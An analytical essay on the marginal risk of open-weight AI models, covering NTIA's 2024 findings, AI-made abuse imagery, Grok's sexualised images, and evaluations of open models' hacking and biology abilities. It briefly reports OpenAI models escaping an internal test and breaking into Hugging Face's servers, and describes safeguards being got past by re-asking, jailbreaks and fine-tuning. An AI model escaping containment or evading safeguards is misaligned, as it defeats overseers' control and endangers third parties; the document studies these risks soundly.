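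MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who argues that such a ban in the US would stop only legitimate companies and researchers, because weights spread around the world within minutes. MacCarthy answers that governments outlaw guns and copyright infringement even though some people break the law. Most users get weights from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on the servers of large cloud companies, which US law can reach. For developers and customers abroad, MacCarthy relies on international cooperation, above all with China.

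This would probably discourage ordinary users and make the largest models inconvenient to run. It would do much less against a foreign government or a criminal who already has the file. The comparison with guns is imperfect because copying a file costs almost nothing. Hedlin adds that if the United States gave up open-weight models, Chinese ones would spread further in other countries, with no American alternative to compete on safety. That is a strong argument against banning all open weights, but a weaker one against testing each powerful model and stopping those that fail.

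### If the gravest dangers lie with closed developers

Some people think comparing open and closed models draws attention to the wrong companies. In the LessWrong post *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) argues that the biggest danger is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors until nobody can contain them. According to danielms, current open-weight models are not capable enough for this, developers behind the frontier lack the computing power, and the systems inside the leading closed companies are far ahead. The remedy would be to stop frontier development, which doesn't require banning open weights. The writer discloses working for a company that serves open-weight models.

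Some evidence supports part of this view. Stout recounts how OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, points out that Anthropic's staff use models more capable than those the public can buy, and proposes that companies do their internal research only with models they have released. Comparing only released models would miss any danger from unreleased ones. Even Amodei is most afraid that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models, perhaps in secret, and use them for war and repression, a risk that has little to do with openness.

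None of this counts against the exclusion, which was never meant to rank dangers. If the worst danger comes from closed developers, a government needs another process to find it. But the complaint is fair when officials have time to pass only one AI law and choose one about open weights.

But a danger need not be the greatest to deserve a rule, and open-weight models may soon match today's closed ones. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. danielms thinks the gap in AI research is probably widening. Both could be right, since they concern different abilities. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes a lead of about six months as somewhat reassuring, because well-behaved closed systems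 could use the time to warn people and prepare defences. It also says that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably share human aims, so these well-behaved systems are still hypothetical.

Six months of preparation may also be too little. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisited an earlier claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic's Claude Mythos had become open-weight in April 2026. Lambert's reason was that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with comparable hacking ability, had been out for over a month with little public sign of disaster. After a wave of critical software flaws came to light in October, Lambert largely stood by the argument but was "nervous" about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word.

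## Which harms passed the test, and which dropped out?

NTIA's 2024 report applied the conditions to many harms. The only ones that clearly passed were AI-made sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented. For most of the others, NTIA found the evidence disputed or missing, so it neither counted them as marginal nor ruled them out.

| Harm | NTIA's verdict | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
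| Sexual images of children and non-consenting adults | More marginal risk than from closed models or older technology | Realistic images are cheap and unlimited, and closed companies can more easily block them |
| Political deepfakes | Some marginal risk, but perhaps no substantial worsening | People can already make them with closed models |
| Disinformation (deliberate falsehoods) | Mixed | More people can produce it, but spreading it may be the hard part |
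| Misinformation (any false or misleading content) | Possible increase, disputed | All models make errors, and false content may reach mostly those who seek it |
| Discrimination | More research needed | Users can remove guardrails, but closed models show bias too |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Unclear | No model at the time helped more than the internet did |
| Cyberattacks | Unclear, varies with the attack and the attacker | Free hacking tools already existed |
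| Military use by rival countries | Unknown | Rivals can also use closed models or build their own |

### Sexual images

NTIA found that open-weight models increase the marginal risk of abusive sexual images "over both existing closed foundation models and existing technologies". This wording closely follows NTIA's first two conditions.

The comparison with older technology is the easier one. Before generative AI, synthetic images of child abuse were mostly unrealistic, for example in the style of anime. Faking a convincing nude picture of a real adult took a lot of time and considerable skill with photo-editing software. With an open-weight model, a user needs only a set of pictures for fine-tuning, and "nudifying" apps built on such models do even that work.

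To compare open models with closed ones, NTIA relied on the controls companies keep over the models they host. It acknowledged that the fake pictures of Taylor Swift came from a closed model, so it claimed only that closed models make this abuse harder.

The agency also gave weight to the volume of images, because it feared that an unlimited supply would overwhelm the platforms' moderators and the police. This is a strong reason, because police who spend time on fabricated pictures have less time for children in immediate danger.

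NTIA's evidence for the difference was weaker than its verdict suggests. It cited research documenting significant increases in such images since open models appeared. But closed image generators spread in the same years, so the increase alone doesn't show how much each kind of model contributed.

### Deepfakes, disinformation and discrimination

On political deepfakes, NTIA wrote that open models had "introduced marginal risk to the integrity of democratic processes". It also concluded that current open models might not make the problem substantially worse, because closed models could already produce such fakes. The two statements are compatible if the added risk is small.

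The agency's examples were mixed. The fake Biden robocalls came from a closed voice model. In India, campaigners for Prime Minister Modi and other politicians used open models to make videos that addressed voters by name. Some accounts after the election suggested that the feared confusion had not occurred and that AI had mainly helped politicians speak to voters in the country's 22 official languages.

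I think the number of people with access mostly explains why fake videos of politicians and fake nudes of private people received such different verdicts, even though the technology is much the same. A handful of propagandists with a closed model could do most of the political damage, because one convincing fake of a president can reach millions of voters. Intimate images harm people one at a time, so each new user can add a new victim. NTIA came close to this point when it remarked that the deepfake problem grows when high-school students everywhere can make fake videos of their classmates.

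The researchers NTIA consulted disagreed about disinformation. Some expected generative models to make propaganda better, cheaper and more plentiful. Others argued that a campaign succeeds only if people see its messages, and that producing falsehoods had never been the bottleneck. If they are right, a model that makes propaganda nearly free adds little risk. NTIA did not decide whether the volume of propaganda might overwhelm the platforms, although it had accepted that argument for sexual images. The different treatment is defensible, because a false news story does hardly any harm if nobody reads it, while a sexual fake can humiliate the person it shows even if only a few classmates see it.

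Tse and colleagues have since described a difference between closed and open-weight models that bears on both political deepfakes and disinformation. The company behind a closed model can add a watermark or other label to everything the model produces. Someone who runs an open-weight model can leave the label out or, if the labeling is built into the model, remove it by fine-tuning. This makes fakes harder to detect and trace. How much this matters depends on whether platforms check for labels and whether viewers heed them.

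Misinformation includes unintended errors. In NTIA's best-known example, lawyers filed court documents citing sources that ChatGPT, a closed model, had invented. The agency still thought open models might let more people produce misleading content at scale. NTIA defined marginal risk broadly at the start of its report, but its chapter on societal harms quoted a narrower definition from Kapoor and colleagues, which covers only intentional misuse. That definition would exclude a chatbot's unintended errors before anyone compared open and closed models.

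NTIA could not say how much the risk of discrimination differs between open and closed models. Users of an open model can remove its guardrails against biased answers and then use it for decisions on loans or medical care, with nobody monitoring the results. But developers have not eliminated bias from closed models either, and the same federal civil-rights laws apply to businesses that use either kind. Open weights also help outside researchers find bias. NTIA therefore asked for more research into whether openness substantially changes the risk. A finding about openness would not help someone refused a loan by a biased closed model, who would have to rely on the civil-rights laws.

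### Weapons and cyberattacks

NTIA saw two ways open weights could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. More people could get a model without safeguards, and they could pass on modified versions without the developer's knowledge. But it found that no model of either kind gave more help than the internet. On that finding, the risk did not yet meet the second condition, which requires a risk to exceed that from search engines and other existing technology.

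The agency called the risk unclear because it was also considering future models. It wanted researchers to measure the difference between tricking a future closed model into helping and modifying an open one, and thought this difference might depend on the model's size and the user's expertise. It added that designing a weapon may not be the hardest part, since an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill.

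NTIA made a partial exception for biological design tools, which are programs for tasks such as designing DNA sequences. These tools could produce something new, whereas a language model mostly repeats published information. Tools with more than 10 billion parameters were only starting to appear, and NTIA said that sufficiently capable tools deserved discussion at any size.

In cybersecurity, NTIA expected the added risk to depend on the method of attack and the attacker's skill. Hackers could already download tools such as Metasploit for free, and some might not bother to rebuild their methods around AI. NTIA thought the largest near-term increase might be in phishing and other attacks that deceive people. Its evidence of actual harm was thin. It reported that Llama 2 "may have helped" attackers steal employees' login details. NTIA's conclusions on both weapons and cybersecurity describe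 the models of mid-2024, and researchers have since measured much stronger abilities, especially in hacking.

One piece of evidence on foreign governments supports both sides. OpenAI told NTIA that it had disrupted hackers linked to foreign states who were using ChatGPT, which it could do partly because it hosts the model. NTIA noted that the incident also suggests adversaries may use closed models even when open ones are available.

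The harm that passed had already happened to many people, while the potentially gravest harms remained unclear. This partly reflects what researchers can observe. Abusive images circulate online, where people can find and count them, but a weapons plot may leave no public trace until it succeeds. A list of harms that have passed will therefore tend to favour harms that have already occurred. NTIA warned that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arrive only after the dangerous models had been released.

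### The clearest pass falls outside the definition

NTIA's main example of a model that people use to make abusive images was Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator whose training data included known images of child sexual abuse. It has 860 million parameters, less than a tenth of NTIA's 10-billion-parameter threshold. NTIA acknowledged that no open model above the threshold could generate images from text at the time, and that it was extrapolating from smaller models throughout its chapter on societal harms.

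Abusive images are a problem for the second condition, which requires a risk to be greater for dual-use foundation models than for AI models outside that legal definition. The evidence showed the opposite. The harm came from small open models, and there was no large open image model to compare them with.

The first condition has the same difficulty. It compares open and closed dual-use models, but there were no open dual-use models for image generation. NTIA did, in substance, compare Stable Diffusion with closed image generators, but this wasn't the comparison it had set out.

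Even with enough parameters, a program that only makes pictures is a poor fit for other parts of the legal definition, such as the requirement for a wide range of uses.

NTIA could reply that larger open models would soon do the same harm, and it warned that the threat would probably grow as open models advanced. That forecast is reasonable, since the original Flux models, which appeared two days after the report, have 12 billion parameters. But under the second and third conditions, a larger model counts only for what it adds to the smaller ones already in circulation. It would add nothing if it only produced pictures that people could already make with Stable Diffusion 1.5. It would have to produce more realistic pictures, be easier to use, or do something new, such as make video.

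I don't think the finding about abusive images was wrong. The parameter cutoff was a poor way to choose which models to examine, and NTIA seems to have ignored it where the harm was obvious. That was sensible, but it means the finding came from looking at the evidence rather than from applying the conditions strictly.

The verdict gives only limited support for a rule against publishing the weights of dual-use models, because such a rule would not have covered Stable Diffusion 1.5. NTIA recognised this and cited abusive images as an example of a serious risk that a badly aimed restriction could miss.

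### Image abuse since the report

Later evidence supports the view that open models matter for this harm. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) describes the arrival of open-source diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion, in 2021–2022 as a significant step-change. These models let people without technical expertise misuse the technology.

Hawkins (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, searched two popular model-sharing sites and found almost 35,000 versions of image generators that users had adapted to depict particular people. These had been downloaded nearly 15 million times since November 2022. Of these, 96% targeted women, and the targets ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Many of the descriptions signalled an intention to make intimate images. Adapting a model in this way can take as few as 20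 pictures and 15 minutes on a consumer computer.

Download counts don't show how many people were harmed, since one person may never use a file and another may make thousands of pictures with it. But this form of sharing depends on open weights. A closed service's customer can pass on a clever prompt, but can't publish a modified copy of the model for strangers to run in private.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) has published the most detailed figures. In *Harm without limits* (2026), it counted 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up 14% from 2024 according to its statement *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). Videos rose from 13 to 3,443, and 65% of the 2025 videos were in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of the criminal videos made without AI.

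These figures imply that the number of still images fell by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to 4,600, because the total rose by only 14% while the number of videos went from almost none to more than 3,400. The number of images then rose again, and the IWF found 6,310 in the first half of 2026, according to *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (bdnews24, 2026). *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the figure for the whole of 2025 as 4,512.

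These swings are a reason to be cautious about any single year's figures. The IWF can count only what its analysts find, and it believes that much of the material sits on private devices or moves through encrypted networks. Its totals also combine images from open and closed models, so they show that the harm is large but don't measure the difference between the two.

Offenders' messages to each other are better evidence of a difference, and they help explain why offenders prefer open models. The IWF reports that members of some dark-web forums warn each other against cloud services such as xAI's Grok Imagine because the company might keep records and identify them. Some forums ban anyone who tries to use these services for this purpose. In December 2025, analysts found 202 adapted models on one forum, including some that reproduced the likenesses of known abuse victims.

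These offenders evidently think that the monitoring of closed services is a real danger to them, and they have every reason to judge it carefully. But this evidence applies mainly to people who prize anonymity. A teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate may know nothing about open weights and use whatever app is easiest. The bdnews24 report adds that a British service that helps children get explicit pictures of themselves removed had already received more reports of faked or manipulated images in 2026 than in all of 2025.

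Nudifying apps also make it harder to compare open and closed models. An app may run on an open-weight model, but its users see only a website, and its operator could monitor them. NTIA counted apps built on open models as part of the risk of openness. That seems right if the operator could not have obtained a closed model for the purpose, but the law can also hold the operator responsible.

### What Grok does to the comparison

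In the last days of 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by X's owner, xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok runs on xAI's own servers and posts its answers publicly on X. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. They conservatively estimated that at least 1.8 million of these were sexualised images of women.

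The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning research group, reached a higher number from a slightly longer period. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the group classified 12,995 of 20,000 sampled images as sexualised, which suggests that about 3 million of the 4.6 million images Grok made were sexualised. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, from which the group estimated a total of more than 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000 for that total.

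The group's definition of "sexualised" included people in swimwear or underwear, so many of these pictures were much milder than the material the IWF counts. They still showed real people, many of whom had not agreed to them. By comparison, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, according to research that Conger and colleagues cite.

A closed service had produced this kind of abuse on a scale that NTIA had not anticipated, which sharply raised R(closed) in the formula D = R(open) − R(closed). For sexualised pictures of adults, D may have become negative during those nine days, although nobody knows how many such pictures people make privately with open models. A regulator who applied the difference condition in early January could have concluded that the harm no longer counted against openness, even though the victims of abuse committed with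 open models would have been no safer than in December.

The effect depends on which harm one measures. The dark-web communities described by the IWF avoid Grok, so we can learn little from its output about the material they produce, and the case for a risk difference there remains strong. For casual humiliation of women on social media, a closed service was probably the worse source that month. Treating "sexual deepfakes" as a single harm would misdescribe both cases. The two still overlap, however, because Grok also made sexualised images of children.

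NTIA had reasoned that companies with closed models can more easily prevent such images, and X's later restrictions on Grok partly support this. On 8 January X limited Grok's image generation on the platform to paying users, and the number of images fell significantly. The following week X said that nobody could ask Grok's public account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing anymore. Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis, though it still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. When Conger and colleagues published their article on 22 January, Grok's app and website still let users make sexual images in private.

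The company could reduce the harm quickly, but acted only after millions of images and an international outcry. The ability to restrict a model helps only if the company uses it. NTIA's comparison treated this ability as a feature of closed models in general, but it varies between companies and can change from week to week.

Openness may have mattered less than the connection to a large platform. The head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate said that earlier nudifying tools had never been so easy to use or so closely tied to a large platform. A user could reply to a woman's photograph, and the altered version would appear publicly under it. An open-weight model connected to X in the same way could have done similar damage. NTIA had noted that the harm depends partly on how widely people can distribute the images, but a comparison between open and closed models leaves out who controls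 distribution.

### A similar filter in 2026

Tse and colleagues apply much the same filter in the framework that Concordia AI and Z.AI published in 2026. They include only risks that open release makes worse or changes, namely misuse and accidents. For example, a company might fine-tune a model on harmless data and accidentally weaken its safeguards without noticing. They leave out loss of human control and systemic risks because they lack substantial evidence that open release worsens or changes them.

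The boundary between accidents and systemic risks isn't sharp. The accidents include the danger that many applications depend on a few open models, inherit the same flaw and fail together, which looks very much like a systemic risk. NTIA had counted a similar danger in favor of open models, because it thought they could reduce society's dependence on a few closed ones. Both views can be right, since open models may increase the variety of models in use, while a flaw in a popular one is harder to fix.

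A risk left off the list can still block a release. The framework adopts "red lines", or unacceptable outcomes, from a companion document, and loss of control is one of them. If a model crosses a red line, the developer is supposed to suspend or postpone the release. The framework thus compares open with closed models to decide which risks need special treatment, but uses limits on the danger itself to decide whether a model is fit for release. This is better than using the comparison for both decisions, because a model could be no more dangerous open than closed and still be too dangerous to release at all.

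The comparison also determines how closely a developer should examine a model:

| Ability compared with the best closed models | Recommended scrutiny |
|---|---|
| Above | The most intensive testing before release, an outside audit and continuous monitoring afterwards |
| Equal | Standardised tests and shared safety guidance |
| Well below | Simplified tests, with the community and industry governing themselves |

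The idea is that a model adds little risk if it only repeats what people can already do cheaply elsewhere. This approach saves effort, but an open model can drop from the middle row to the bottom one when companies with closed models release something better, even though it is just as dangerous as before. Open models usually trail closed ones by some months, so most releases would fall below the top row. Z.AI publishes open models and has a commercial interest in light rules, but it was more careful with GLM-5.3 than that interest would suggest. It first let selected security partners test the model in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

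A model's distance from the frontier can be a poor guide to its risk. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was small, and closed image generators soon surpassed it, but it was good enough for abuse and anyone could adapt it. The framework covers only general-purpose models whose riskiest abilities approach or match the frontier, so it would not have applied to Stable Diffusion 1.5. Its red lines concern cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, mass manipulation and loss of control, but not sexual images, the harm that most clearly passed NTIA's test.

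## How is the difference between open and closed models measured?

NTIA specified what to compare but not how to measure it. Kapoor and colleagues had proposed a procedure five months earlier. They adapted it from threat modelling, which security engineers use to work out who might attack a computer system and how. It has six steps:

1. Specify the threat: who would misuse the model, with what resources, and how.
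2. Describe the existing risk, without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, both technical and legal.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against what open models add.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

### One threat, step by step

One threat that Kapoor and colleagues analyzed using all six steps is automated vulnerability detection, which means using software to search programs for security holes. They listed individual hackers, small groups and state-sponsored teams as the possible attackers. They excluded writing malicious software, which is a separate danger that needs its own analysis, and complained that researchers often lump the two together.

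The existing risk was considerable. A defender has to worry about every security hole because an attacker needs only one that works. Attackers had long used Metasploit, as well as fuzzers, which feed a program malformed input until something breaks.

Defenders could run the same tools on their software first, pay outsiders to report flaws, and build protection in layers so that one flaw wouldn't expose everything behind it.

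For the fourth step, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which attackers had successfully used an open model to find security holes automatically. Sellers on the dark web advertised tools for this, but it was unclear whether the tools ran on open models. Even if the provider of a closed model monitors its customers, it may not be able to tell attackers from defenders, because companies' own security staff also search for holes.

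They were optimistic about the ease of defence. Researchers had used language models to increase the coverage of a popular fuzzing tool, and Google had added them to its malware scanner, VirusTotal. Defenders also have better access to their own systems than attackers do, which should help them get more out of automated analysis.

Their conclusion that the marginal risk was low depended on the assumptions they listed in the sixth step. They assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. The last assumption now looks doubtful. *Open-weight models*, a page collecting work by the research group Epoch AI, describes an October 2026 experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.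 The browser's developers had published these fixes but not yet shipped them, so attackers could have struck before users could update.

Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies, each on a different threat, against their six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. The studies of targeted phishing, cybersecurity, disinformation and biological weapons offered no evidence on the fourth step, the one that matters most for marginal risk. The studies of voice-cloning scams, intimate images and child abuse images addressed it at least partly. Kapoor and colleagues added that an incomplete study isn't necessarily flawed but can't show an increased risk by itself.

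The procedure is a checklist that produces no score, so two people could follow every step and still disagree about how much risk open models add. It also covers only threats that people have already thought of. Most measurements since then have been narrower, comparing how well open and closed models perform the same dangerous tasks.

### How a weaker model can be more dangerous

A model's ability is only part of its risk. The expected harm from misuse is roughly a product:

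expected harm = attempts × share that get past safeguards × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 criminals a year each try to use a closed model for one computer break-in, and another 1,000 try with an open-weight model. Break-ins attempted with the closed model succeed 60% of the time, compared with 20% for the open-weight model. But the closed developer's safeguards stop 95% of the criminals, so only 50 get through and 30 succeed. Nobody stops the users of the open-weight model, and 200 succeed. The two models would do equal harm only if the closed developer let through a third of the criminals.

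Access, cost and monitoring all affect the number of attempts at misuse. People who could not get an account with a closed company can download an open-weight model, and a cheap model lets them try more often. Monitoring discourages repeated attempts because a customer who misuses a closed service risks losing the account, while someone using a private copy loses only computing time.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The direction of the result is plausible, but Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, so an independent test would be more convincing.

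Ability still matters, because attempts with no chance of success do no harm. It is also much easier to measure than the number of criminals who will attempt harm. It therefore makes sense to measure ability first, as long as nobody mistakes the result for a measurement of risk.

### How far behind are open models at hacking?

Researchers often express a difference in ability as a capability lag. They give open and closed models the same tests, find the closed model that scored about as well as the open one, and count the months between the two releases.

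The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this for hacking in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as attacking websites and breaking codes. Eighteen of them suited people with a technical background but little security experience, while the eight hardest called for ten years of experience or more. Each model had five attempts at each task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. (Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.)

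The second kind of test was the cyber range, a simulated network that a model has to attack from start to finish without help. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

| Open-weight model | Short tasks | The Last Ones |
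|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released 4 months earlier | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

AISI concluded that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed models, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for models released between January and September 2025. The new range fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro. On the simulated network, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that had not been among the best at hacking, so its lag on that test must have been longer than seven months.

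AISI treated the network results as weaker evidence because it had only a few simulated networks to test on. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, and the test can't distinguish a lack of hacking skill from an inability to keep a long plan going. The networks also had no active defenders. But AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. Safeguards were hardly an obstacle. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got round this by asking again a few times.

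The difference in cost was larger than the difference in ability. A full-length run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus. On short tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both always solved, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek cost 28 cents. These figures are based on the developers' advertised prices, and actual computing costs may differ.

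### The joint test of Kimi K3

Later that month AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shortly before the company published the weights. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared the model with GLM-5.2 and the leading American models.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models |
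|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn real software flaws into exploits, or working methods of attack. It uses 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs embedded in web pages. The most serious exploits let an attacker run any program on the victim's computer. Kimi K3 produced none of these. The best American models produced them for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

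However, Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts. An unreliable attacker can still be dangerous if it can easily try again. With a true success rate of 10% and independent attempts, 22 tries would give a 90% chance of at least one success. The true rate is uncertain, though, because one success in ten attempts is compatible with anything from below 1% to about 45%. A real company might also notice the failed attempts, whereas the simulation had no penalty for setting off alarms.

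The institutes switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, while Kimi K3's own safeguards did not prevent it from attempting attacks. The test was a fair comparison of hacking skill, and it showed that Kimi K3 was less skilled at hacking. But it did not establish whether Kimi K3 posed less risk, because the public versions of the American models have safeguards, so a criminal could not have obtained the performance in the right-hand column simply by signing up. The institutes called their results preliminary because they could run only a few tests on Kimi K3 and estimated its overall ability from ExploitBench alone.

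The Decoder suggests why Kimi K3 did worse at hacking than at general tasks. If Moonshot trained it on Claude's answers, as the White House alleges, the training data would have contained few advanced attacks, because Anthropic's filters block such requests. This is speculation, but if it is right, the safeguards on a closed model can also limit what an open-weight model learns from it.

### Why the lag figures disagree

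Other estimates cover different abilities. CAISI (2026) combined tests from five domains to judge DeepSeek V4 Pro. Epoch AI maintains an index of general ability and another for cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026) summarise the October result for the cybersecurity index in *The Epoch Brief*.

| Measured by | Published | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
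| CAISI | May 2026 | Five domains, one model | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The Decoder also reports that Lyptus Research rated hacking tasks by how long they take a person and estimated that open models were 5.7 months behind closed ones.

The choice of tests explains some of the disagreement. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on AISI's short hacking tasks but eight months behind on CAISI's broader set. A single test can also put an open model ahead of a closed one. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's closed Fable 5 on CyberGym, which tests how well models find known security holes. But GLM-5.3 was behind the best closed models on Epoch's index, which draws on several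 tests.

The measured gap also depends on which dates researchers compare. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mantell and Stewart seem to have counted back from October, when they were writing, which gives six to seven months. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, so counting from one release to the other, as AISI does, gives about four or five months. The higher figure in October is therefore not evidence that the gap had widened since July. Mantell and Stewart also warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

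A lag in months doesn't measure the difference in ability between the models either. By October the best closed models scored 171 on the same index, 11 points above GLM-5.3. If closed developers start improving their models faster, the same six-month lag will mean a larger difference in ability.

The newest comparison is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026). Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. AISI found that it performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger security than before. This again puts the lag at four or five months, and AISI judged that the gap had "broadly held". But the attacks anyone can now carry out with an open-weight model are more advanced than they were in July. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos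 at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each successful attack cost about $42.

Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before publishing the weights. That may have helped against some kinds of attack, but the model refused none of AISI's tasks, and AISI didn't need to modify it.

Closed models have meanwhile improved. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed the institute's hardest network. A week earlier, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) had reported that the closed models GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their safeguards off, solved its hardest network to date in every completed run.

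### When only vetted users get the best closed models

The companies with the strongest closed models no longer give everyone access to their models' full hacking ability. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access only to trusted defenders. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models best at exploiting security holes.

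If the vetting works, criminals can't use these models. The best hacking model available to them may be an open-weight one, even though open-weight models are months behind the closed frontier. Vetting lowers the risk from closed models by keeping most would-be attackers away from the strongest ones. An open-weight model that is only as good at hacking as one of those closed models can therefore add a great deal of risk.

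The lag then measures the defenders' head start. Fasano and colleagues say that defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. This partly supports Kapoor and colleagues' assumption that defenders would have better tools than attackers. But defenders still have to fix the vulnerabilities they find, and users have to install the fixes, so a head start of a few months may not be enough.

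Restricting access to models can also shut out defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety organisation, calls this overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. This objection is persuasive for organisations with small security teams, but a technology company that can adapt quickly may gain much more from an open model.

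Because of vetting, researchers also need to say which version of a closed model they are testing. To find out what a new open-weight model would give criminals today, they should compare it with the closed models that criminals can use, safeguards included. Tests of closed models without safeguards are more useful for forecasting, because they show what open-weight models may be able to do some months later. The criticism that released models are a poor baseline is a separate issue.

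### Biology: the worst-case test of gpt-oss

Researchers can let a model attack a simulated network, but they can't safely let it help someone make a real biological weapon. They test for biological risk mostly with questions about laboratory work and tasks such as finding the mistake in an experimental procedure.

OpenAI used such tests before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) criticised developers for testing only the released version of a model, usually by counting how often it refused dangerous requests. The OpenAI researchers instead modified the model themselves, as an attacker would. They assumed the attacker was a skilled team with millions of dollars for computing that could train an existing model further but could not build one as good from scratch.

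The researchers further trained the larger model, which has about 120 billion parameters, until it refused almost nothing, without damaging its general ability. They then trained one version to be as good as possible at biology, with the help of a web browser, and another to be good at hacking.

Wallace and colleagues compared the biology version with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with a version of OpenAI's closed o3 that didn't refuse requests. Where they had the data, they also compared it with human experts. The biology version beat o3 by one point on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and did worse on OpenAI's other biology tests. It generally did better than the other open-weight models, though often only slightly. In outside tests with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, it averaged about the same as o3 and three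 to five points more than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. The hacking version did worse than o3.

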